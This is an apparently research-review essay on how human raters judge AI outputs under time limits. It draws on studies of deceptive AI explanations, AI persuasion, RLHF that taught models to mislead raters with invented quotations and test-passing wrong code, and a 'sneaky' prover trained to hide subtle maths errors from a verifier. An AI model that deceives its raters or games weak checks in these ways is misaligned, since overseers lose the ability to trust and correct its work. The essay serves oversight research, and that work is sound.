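Workers shown a single explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and did worse on those claims than people with no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so nothing seems to have prompted them to slow down.

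The two-sided explanations made workers less trusting of ChatGPT, with no sign that they made workers better at finding its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. If we count every disagreement with ChatGPT's original verdict as a rejection, workers with one explanation rejected 35% of wrong verdicts and 13% of right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.74. Workers with two explanations rejected 56% of wrong verdicts and 27% of right ones, a d′ of about 0.76.

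One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third in its supporting explanation and correctly placed him fifth in its opposing one. Anyone who reads both can see that they disagree, but needs an outside source to tell which is right.

Workers who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried. A careful reader can spot that contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. As models become more consistent, though, raters will have fewer such contradictions to find.

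Si and colleagues recorded how long workers took but didn't limit their time or measure how reflective they were. Among workers who saw a single explanation, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54). This could be chance, since the group had only 16 people and four other groups showed no such pattern. Workers also chose their own pace, so the correlation doesn't establish that taking longer made them less accurate.

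### Honest and deceptive explanations

ChatGPT's mistakes in that experiment were accidental. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced wrong explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." after a false headline. Their 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation. Half the feedback was deceptive in both cases.

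A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. If participants started out mostly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move at most one point towards the truth, but three points away from it. The larger changes therefore don't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

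On trivia, the AI's verdict alone had a large effect, and adding a deceptive explanation had no detectable further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. People may also defer to the AI more readily when they have little knowledge to weigh against its answer.

Danry and colleagues used three CRT questions to measure how inclined people were to reflect, but didn't vary how long they could think. Higher scores didn't significantly protect people against deceptive feedback, with or without an explanation. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because the estimates were imprecise and being inclined to reflect isn't the same as having more time. Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But they reported their knowledge after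 rating the headline, so believing it may have made them feel well informed.

People were less swayed by deceptive explanations when these didn't logically support the verdict. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after such explanations than after deceptive ones that did support it. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), also reports that logically invalid explanations were less credible. The comparison is between different explanations for only 28 headlines, so something other than logic may account for part of the difference.

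Extra thought could help readers notice that an explanation doesn't support a headline, but examining the logic alone wouldn't tell them whether the explanation is true. One false headline claimed that an organisation had announced an event with a particular name, and GPT-3's explanation described a bus tour with a different name. A reader who takes a moment can see that the tour doesn't confirm the event. Another false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy and then delete Facebook, and GPT-3 asserted that he had offered to buy the company. If true, this would support most of the headline, so a reader who checks only the logic may be reassured. To find the error, they would have to know or look up whether Musk made the offer.

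### Arguments against common sense

Lack of knowledge can't explain every case in which people yield to an argument. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used questions about everyday life, on which almost anyone is an expert. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer on the grounds that many people share their bedrooms. The researchers had chosen GPT-4o after four people compared arguments from several models and most often picked its arguments as the best and most believable, so the arguments were mildly selected for persuasiveness.

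Participants made 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table averages results from two sets of questions, and its ratings without arguments come from an earlier study.

| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
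| For and against | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, including arguments on both sides. Even an argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues that an obvious answer is merely plausible. Some of the change may also come from differences between the groups of raters. Still, arguments for and against a wrong answer moved its rating in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless the arguments themselves had an effect.

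The experiment didn't measure time or people's tendency to reflect. The paper reports an "anchoring effect", in which answers with higher initial ratings tended to gain less, or lose more, after people read an argument. But the initial ratings came from the earlier study, so they can't show whether individuals stuck to their own first impressions. The pattern could arise simply because unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones.

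### Correcting a first impression or defending it

The headline experiment supports the corrective account for short, implausible claims. It also counts against the political version of the motivated account, though the interval is too wide to rule that version out. It provides much weaker evidence about whether people look for reasons to support a first impression when they have no political stake in it.

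Such a stake may not be necessary, since the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in the wrong ones. A long answer contains more true claims to confirm than a lone headline does, so deliberation could correct a first impression of a headline but strengthen a first impression of a long, well-argued answer.

The experiments with explanations don't show which of the two accounts is right, because none of them varied how much people deliberated. In some ways they don't fit either account. Many of the workers who judged ChatGPT's verdicts had no opinion to correct or defend until ChatGPT gave them one. With the common-sense questions, people probably had a sound first impression, and what they read then led them away from it. Whether a few more minutes would have helped probably depends on whether they spent the time looking for other evidence or going over the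 same argument.

### How persuasive AI has become

GPT-3 and ChatGPT's 2023 model are weak by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, an AI or a human tried to change someone's opinion on a policy question. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions.

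AI moved opinions about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did on a 100-point scale, and the elite debaters moved them about 8 points more. Sixteen hours of paid preparation and coaching didn't close the gap. In a separate experiment, an AI raised the average donation to charity by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for canvassers. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

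AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters until Hackenburg and colleagues restricted its messages to human length and speed, which made the two equally persuasive. Its usual messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The restricted version sent about 55 words every 92 seconds and made about 12 such claims per conversation. The restriction gave people more time per claim but also removed two-thirds of the claims, so the result doesn't show that extra time helps people resist persuasion. Sending the long messages slowly would separate the two effects.

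None of this measures how well people detect errors. Policy opinions and donations have no gold label, and someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Participants also had no instructions to look for false claims, so the results can't be used to estimate a false approval rate. The closest evidence is that the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). That is worrying, but it reflects a general impression after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. A rater with sources and instructions to check each claim might do much better.

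Conspiracy theories provide a closer test, because their central claims are usually true or false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested models that argued for or against a theory that participants were unsure about, in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so participants could still change their minds when given the missing evidence.

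## AI answers trained to win a rater's approval

In several of the experiments on deceptive explanations, researchers told a model to defend a false claim or allowed it to lie. RLHF might produce misleading answers without such instruction or permission, because it rewards whatever raters approve, and raters approve some wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

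### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues took questions from QuALITY and kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. The model had to choose one and argue for it. For the programming task, a second model wrote solutions to algorithmic problems from the APPS collection. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

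The reading model first learned to imitate answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate experiment, and the programming model first learned to imitate correct programs. Reinforcement learning then trained both models to score highly on an automatic reward.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. A task-specific one predicted people's verdicts on arguments like these. A general one predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle.

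That rule imitated raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with raters' verdicts. Training on this reward therefore pushed the model towards programs that raters would approve, whether or not they worked.

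The 35 raters on the reading task were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the story. The raters on the coding task were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably more careful than most. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an output.

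### More approvals without more right answers

Training made raters approve more outputs but hardly increased the number of correct ones. The false approval rates below cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question.

| Task and reward | False approval rate, before → after | Raters' error rate, before → after | Rise in approvals |
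|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Code, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

These rates are based on about 100 questions per row. If each output had one rater, the 18-point rise on code has a margin of error of about 13 points. Wen and colleagues also compared each rater's error rates on the two versions. More than 70% of the reading raters and nine of the ten programmers did worse on the trained version. The average increase in error rate was statistically significant in all three cases, though only barely for code (p = 0.049).

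For two of the three rewards, the error rates suggest that raters did not simply become more trusting. About half the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false approval rate would by itself add about 12 points to the error rate. More trusting raters would also have approved more right answers, which would have offset some of that increase. With the task-specific reward, errors rose by 15.6 points, so there is no sign of such an offset. The figures for code show the same pattern. With the general reward, errors rose by only 7.4 points, so greater trust probably explains part of the change there.

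Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Raters on the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the earlier version's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model. The lawyers who judged legal documents left most of their time unused, but these raters used nearly all of theirs, so a longer limit could have changed their verdicts.

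Raters on the reading task were also wrong on more than 40% of answers before the AI was trained to win their approval, although Wen and colleagues inflated this figure somewhat by counting "unsure" as a rejection. Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story and saw no arguments, were wrong on 30% to 38% of similar questions. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that reading a story and a one-sided argument for three minutes is a poor way to tell which answer is right.

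### How the wrong outputs passed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the invented passages became more convincing. Early on, they were often irrelevant, and some supported the other answer. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with what looked like a long quotation, full of figures about the economic benefits for Britain and Australia. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as the reason.

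The trained model also used real quotations misleadingly. In one story, creatures called Belphins govern the Earth, and the question was whether they are robots or an alien race. The trained model chose the wrong answer, aliens, and supported it with fragments of the story. The rater thought these were exactly the evidence needed. The earlier version had also chosen aliens and quoted the story, but its rater noticed that the quotation didn't rule out robots.

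Contradictions also became rarer. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. The crowdworkers who judged ChatGPT's explanations relied on the same clue to catch its mistakes. Reinforcement learning with a reward that favours coherent arguments should remove that clue.

Raters would need different amounts of time to catch these faults. A text search shows within seconds whether a story contains a quotation, and software could run that search for every rater, as it did in Michael and colleagues' debates. To see that a genuine quotation is misleading, a rater has to read the text around it and perhaps much of the story, and three minutes is too short for that.

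The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first. On one puzzle, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

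A made-up example shows why testing for longer may not help. Suppose 35 of 100 programs are correct, and 45 of the 65 wrong ones fail a simple test. A program that passes then has a 64% chance of being correct (35 out of 55). Now suppose that after training, 35 programs are still correct but all the wrong ones pass simple tests. Passing one then leaves the chance at 35%, and a rater who doubles the number of simple tests learns nothing more. The rater could learn more from a single test with a very large input, but the raters in the pilot didn't write tests like that.

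### Problems in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this experiment and found what they consider major bugs in its code. They describe the bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the original paper.

In the reading task, neither reward model received the story. Each scored an argument from the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to tell whether it was right. (An appendix table in the original paper does list the reward models' inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so a reader would probably take both omissions for shorthand.)

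The language model received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for about 86% to 88% of the questions, they didn't. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The version that Wen and colleagues had released from before reinforcement learning already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

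A model trained this way can seldom increase its reward by finding the right answer, because it lacks the relevant part of the story and the reward model couldn't confirm the answer. But it can still increase its reward by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues therefore think the experiment came close to deliberately training a model to mislead, although Wen and colleagues presented the misleading behavior as an accident of ordinary RLHF.

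The problems were milder in the programming task. The software cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This tight limit could favour short, dense programs, which might explain some of the loss of readability.

### One corrected run

Chandna and colleagues corrected and repeated only one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts than Llama 2. They also had the model write its argument before stating its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

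To find out which change mattered, the researchers shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the new language model and the new order of writing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full story. This seems a strong reason to doubt that accuracy would have stayed flat if the training had been well built.

The same run complicates their explanation of what went wrong originally. The story was missing again, but reward hacking, which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, didn't occur, so the missing story alone can't account for the original result. Their definition is also narrow. Accuracy barely changed in the original experiment, and the worrying finding was that wrong answers became more convincing. That could happen even if accuracy stayed flat or rose to 72%, because the false approval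 rate concerns only the 28% of answers that remain wrong.

Chandna and colleagues found no evidence of reward hacking after the corrections, but they didn't repeat the study with human raters, which would be needed to show whether people judge the corrected model's wrong answers as well as they judged the earlier version's. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they attribute the missing experiments to a tight academic budget. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and question only whether the original experiment is good evidence that ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

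The original team considers the limits realistic. It replied to the critique that common training software also cuts off long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. The team withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document, and the judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't see the story either. It still considers the misleading behaviour unintended, though it accepts that intention is a matter of degree.

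Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentioned these limits as design choices, and that the judges in the earlier experiments had other aids that the reward model lacked. The critics seem right that this wasn't a standard RLHF pipeline, since a company that wanted correct answers about a document would give the model the document. But the team's comparison with hurried raters is reasonable. A rater who has three minutes to judge an answer about a forty-page contract can't read the whole contract, and a reward model trained on that rater's labels will reflect what the rater missed.

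### What the human ratings still show

None of these bugs affected how people judged the finished outputs. The raters had the full story or could run the program, they didn't know which version they were judging, and their false approval rate rose by 18 to 24 points with all three rewards. The experiment is therefore still evidence that wrong outputs become harder to judge when training optimizes them against a weak check. It is much weaker evidence about how often or how strongly normal RLHF has this effect, and the reading figures probably overstate it.

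The programming result holds up best against criticism. The design openly used a weak check, giving full reward to any program that passed two simple tests. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect on code. The result also comes closest to comparing ordinary mistakes with optimized outputs, because the earlier version of the model had learned by copying correct programs, and nothing had selected its errors for being hard to notice. That is less true of the reading model, which started from a version that had learned from debaters trying to persuade a judge. The main weakness of the programming result is that it depends on ten students.

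As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the weak rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to make wrong outputs so convincing. The rise in correctness also suggests that the reading model had some room to improve, if its training used the same shortened stories.

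In the control, many raters chose "unsure" on the reading task, because the training had rewarded only the choice of answer and the explanations were unconvincing. On the code task in the control, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. With the weak rewards, more raters approved wrong reading answers with 100% confidence. A company that takes a longer second look only at items that raters doubt would miss those answers.

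*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also provides evidence that RLHF weakens the link between a model's claims and the truth. It measured what an assistant said when its information indicated that something was good, bad or unknown. After RLHF, the assistant made explicitly positive claims in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown and 67.9% of cases where it was negative, both significantly more often than before. These figures don't measure how well people recognize false or unsupported claims, so they support only the first half of the argument.

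### Maths solutions in 45 seconds

Training can make outputs harder to judge even when it doesn't reward approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer during training because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

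Contractors hired as raters had a strict 45-second limit to decide whether a solution was valid. They couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told they might not have time to read everything. The main study had 75 raters and collected 15,983 judgments. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four of these raters, who did no better than chance. Each rater worked for at most four hours, to limit fatigue and learning. Each saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of training, so a rater couldn't score well by approving more as the model improved.

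Before the model's training, raters could reliably tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model. The drop was largest on problems the model couldn't solve consistently, where a company would most need raters to catch the model's errors.

This result seems to conflict with the control experiment, in which training on correctness did little harm, partly because the two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues' control measured how often people approved wrong outputs, while Kirchner and colleagues reported accuracy over right and wrong solutions together. An unreadable solution can lower accuracy without persuading anyone, since a confused rater may reject a correct solution or guess. The time limits also differed. At the reading pace Bowman and colleagues assume, a rater reads roughly 125 to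 250 words in 45 seconds, so a solution that works the problem three ways could easily be too long to finish.

More time would probably restore some of the accuracy raters lost on solutions that were merely long. It would help less with the unintelligible solutions from late in training, which a rater might not be able to follow even with unlimited time. Kirchner and colleagues didn't separate these two kinds of solution.

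### A helpful model and a sneaky one

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model whose solutions are easy to check. Their method is a game in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small model (the verifier) scores them. In the runs that people judged, the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. The prover plays either a helpful role, writing correct solutions that the verifier should accept, or a sneaky one, writing incorrect solutions meant to be accepted as well.

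Each round starts by training a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from all the earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier. Its reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the other solutions in the same batch:

R = c · r · V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and r is +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. A sneaky prover with an incorrect solution has c · r = (−1)(−1) = +1, so a more convincing solution earns it more points. It loses points for a convincing solution that is correct. The next verifier trains on the incorrect solutions that fooled the previous one, which makes it harder to fool.

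The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. One early solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted 3 hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A later one calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It was clear and orderly, but it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons when three were enough. When GPT-4 scored small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion still scored very badly while the average improved, which is consistent with a single flaw among sound steps.

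In an earlier pilot with only 10 raters and a one-minute limit, raters were fairly good at judging these solutions, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or boredom could have caused the decline, while practice would have improved their accuracy and hidden part of any real decline. The pilot is therefore only suggestive, though its result is consistent with the examples and GPT-4's scores.

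The paint error is search-limited for almost any adult, meaning they would recognize it if they checked the right step. A rater who checks each calculation will find it, and a calculator would help more than another minute of rereading. The misleading quotations in the reading task are quite different, because the rater has to understand a long story to see the problem. Both outputs were optimized for approval, but a rater can finish checking every step of a ten-line maths solution.

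The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. Ordinary RLHF gives models a similar incentive. The verifier improved between rounds, but raters' accuracy on this prover's solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds. This result doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' findings, because the pilot's flaws apply here too and the pilot compared rounds with each other, not with the model from before training.

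The main study gives better evidence about the helpful prover, whose solutions raters judged more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, people could check its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and its solutions were correct much more often. However, it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for easier checking a legibility tax.

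### Rewriting a solution for the rater

Kim and Lee try to avoid that tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. On a test of 1,024 maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right by itself and 56.9% with the translator. A prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. The models were small, and the original method may have done unusually badly here, partly because the prover could not work through the problem before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

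The study included no human experiments. Translation generally made the solutions shorter and more structured, which would probably save raters time, but nobody has measured whether people judge the translated solutions more accurately.

A faithful translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of its answers here. If it made these as clear and convincing as the correct solutions, raters could do worse than with a muddled original that made them wary. Kim and Lee's training reward partly reduces this risk, because it stops favouring the most convincing version when the solver's answer is wrong. A human study of this method should therefore report the false approval rate as well as overall speed and accuracy.

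### Crossing time with optimization

Neither Wen nor Kirchner varied the time limit. Kirchner's pilot allowed 60 seconds and the main study 45, but they used different people and different solutions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the extra 15 seconds. Wen and Kirchner each measured how much harder optimized outputs are to judge at a fixed limit. Their results can't show whether a longer limit would narrow, widen or not change the gap in difficulty between optimized outputs and honest mistakes.

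Experiments that vary both the time limit and the optimization seem to be very rare, if they exist at all. *DecepChain* (2025) varied only the optimization. Its 15 participants trusted plausible-looking but wrong reasoning almost as often as a normal model's reasoning, but they all had 30 seconds per answer. Participants were also told to judge plausibility at first glance and not to check step by step, so they would have had little use for extra time.

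One reason to expect longer time limits to help in the reading task is that when new readers took their time over QuALITY's questions, their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. Someone with half an hour should therefore recognise most of the wrong answers, however good the argument for them is. But those readers had not first read a persuasive case for the wrong answer. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes had read one, and they became more confident in its wrong answers.

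A direct test would need four groups of judgments: honest mistakes and optimized errors, each under a short limit and a long one, with the limits assigned at random. Suppose the longer limit cuts the false approval rate by 20 points for honest mistakes but only 10 points for optimized errors. The experiment would then need about 780 judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With limits of 3 and 15 minutes, and as many correct outputs as wrong ones, that comes to about 940 hours of rating, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' whole study.

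Short maths solutions would take much less time to rate. With limits of 45 seconds and 3 minutes, the same design needs about 6,300 judgments and 200 hours. Kirchner and colleagues collected more than twice as many judgments, which took at most 200 hours at 45 seconds each.

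## A simple model of added time against honest and optimized errors

The detection curve rises towards a ceiling k at a pace set by the time constant τ. It gives some idea of what an experiment that varied both time and optimization might find. All numbers in the model below are illustrative.

### Buried errors and unrecognisable ones

Suppose each wrong output contains a single error. Type A and type B errors are both search-limited. Type A errors are easy to find, like a wrong year in the first line of a summary, while type B errors are buried, like the misreported clause from the forty-page lease. Type C errors are mostly knowledge-limited, like the dangerous drug combination when the rater is a layperson. In the honest mix, 70% of errors are type A, 20% are type B and 10% are type C.

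| Errors | k | τ | Found in 4 minutes | Found in 16 minutes | Found in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.9 | 2 minutes | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| B only | 0.9 | 20 minutes | 16% | 50% | 86% |
| C only | 0.1 | 2 minutes | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Honest mix | – | – | 59% | 74% | 81% |

Increasing rating time from 4 to 16 minutes raises detection by 15 percentage points in the honest mix. The same increase raises detection by 33 points if training has left only B errors, and by about one point if it has left only C errors.

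In this model, added time can therefore help more against optimized errors than against honest ones if the optimized errors are only hard to find (B). It hardly helps if recognizing them requires knowledge the rater lacks. Even with more time, raters find fewer B errors in 16 minutes than honest errors in 4.

The comparison also depends on how much time raters start with. During roughly the first five minutes, an extra minute catches more errors in the honest mix than among B errors, because raters are still finding the easy errors in that mix. Going from one minute to three raises detection by 26 points in the honest mix and by 8 points for B errors. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about time and optimization only because one used short time limits and the other used long ones.

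### Retraining against the longer limit

A longer limit also changes what training rewards. Suppose the model can't answer certain questions correctly, so training can only replace one type of error with another. Under a 4-minute limit, 95% of the errors on these questions are type B and 5% are type C. The company then raises the limit to 16 minutes, and raters approve about 50% of B errors and 90% of C errors. If each round of training multiplies each type's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to total 100%, the ratio of C errors to B errors grows by a factor of about 1.8 per round.

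| Rounds after the change | B errors | C errors | Found in 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 48% |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 36% |
| 8 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 12 | 2% | 98% | 11% |

After eight rounds, raters find 16% of errors in 16 minutes, the same share they used to find in 4 minutes. If the limit had stayed at 4 minutes, raters would have approved B errors almost as often as C errors, so C errors would have spread slowly. After twelve rounds, C errors would have made up 13% of the total, and raters would still have found 15% of all errors.

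The detection rate does not measure how many outputs are wrong, so that result is not by itself a reason to keep the short limit. Suppose the model can answer the questions and starts with 60% correct answers, 38% B errors and 2% C errors. Raters approve every correct answer. After eight rounds, 14% of outputs are wrong with the 4-minute limit and less than 2% with the 16-minute limit, even though raters with the longer limit miss most of the errors that remain.

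Real training probably includes both kinds of question, so a company should track how many wrong outputs get through as well as the share that raters catch. To count the ones that get through, it needs some labels from people who can recognise C errors.

### Premises that could fail

The shift to C errors can happen only if training finds them, and training can only reinforce outputs that the model sometimes produces. Some tasks have few errors that a patient rater couldn't recognise. Graduate chemistry has plenty of these C errors, but most claims about a short story can be checked by reading it. Where C errors are scarce, training could instead favour B errors that take longer to find. If τ rose from 20 minutes to 60, detection in 16 minutes would fall from 50% to 21%.

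Raters in the model never learn. In practice, a rater who hears about a missed drug interaction may recognise it next time, which turns a C error into an A error. The hurried readers in the QuALITY experiment improved with practice. But raters need feedback to learn, and items with known answers can provide it.

Such items could also motivate raters. Label accuracy depends on effort, and raters may rely on an AI assistant, so *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a payment scheme in which raters earn a bonus for answering these items correctly.

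Ignoring false alarms makes long sessions look better than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, with the honest mix of errors. Raters catch three more errors in 16 minutes than in 4. If the extra time also raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 5% to 10%, they reject four more correct outputs, and label accuracy falls slightly. With only B errors, raters would catch between six and seven more, so label accuracy would rise. With only C errors, they would be unlikely to catch even one more and would still reject four more correct outputs.

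Finally, the model's curve can only rise with added time, but the true curve may fall for some persuasive outputs, as the freelancers' growing confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers suggests.

### Three quick raters or one slow one

A company with 12 minutes to spend on each output could give them all to one rater, or give 4 minutes each to three raters and take a majority vote. The usual argument for voting assumes independent errors. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

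0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With nine such raters, it is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose that a quarter of the outputs contain something that misleads every rater, such as an invented but realistic quotation, and raters are right 93.3% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of three is right only 74.0% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 75%.

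Voting can even reduce accuracy on outputs that mislead most but not all raters. If each rater has a 40% chance of judging such an output correctly, a majority vote of three has a 35% chance. Over a whole set of items, a majority vote can have a higher error rate than its average voter, though never more than twice as high, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

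The three-type model shows a similar problem with buried errors. The table assumes that all three raters can recognise the same errors, that they search independently, and that each wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs however long they look.

| Use of 12 minutes | A errors found | B errors found | C errors found | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater for 12 minutes | 90% | 41% | 10% | 5% |
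| Three raters for 4 minutes, majority vote | 86% | 8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Three raters for 4 minutes, any objection | 90% | 41% | 10% | 14% |

Each rater finds only 16% of B errors in 4 minutes, so two of the three seldom find the same one. When only one rater has found the error, a majority vote approves the output anyway. Rejecting the output whenever anyone objects avoids this but nearly triples wrongful rejections. A better rule would be to ask each objector to point to the error and have someone check that passage, which takes much less time than another search.

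### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Statisticians often summarise shared errors with an effective number of raters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. With ρ = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) shows that a very large group behaves roughly like 1/ρ independent voters, so with ρ = 0.2 the limit is about five. In the example with the realistic quotation, ρ is 0.78, and the three raters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

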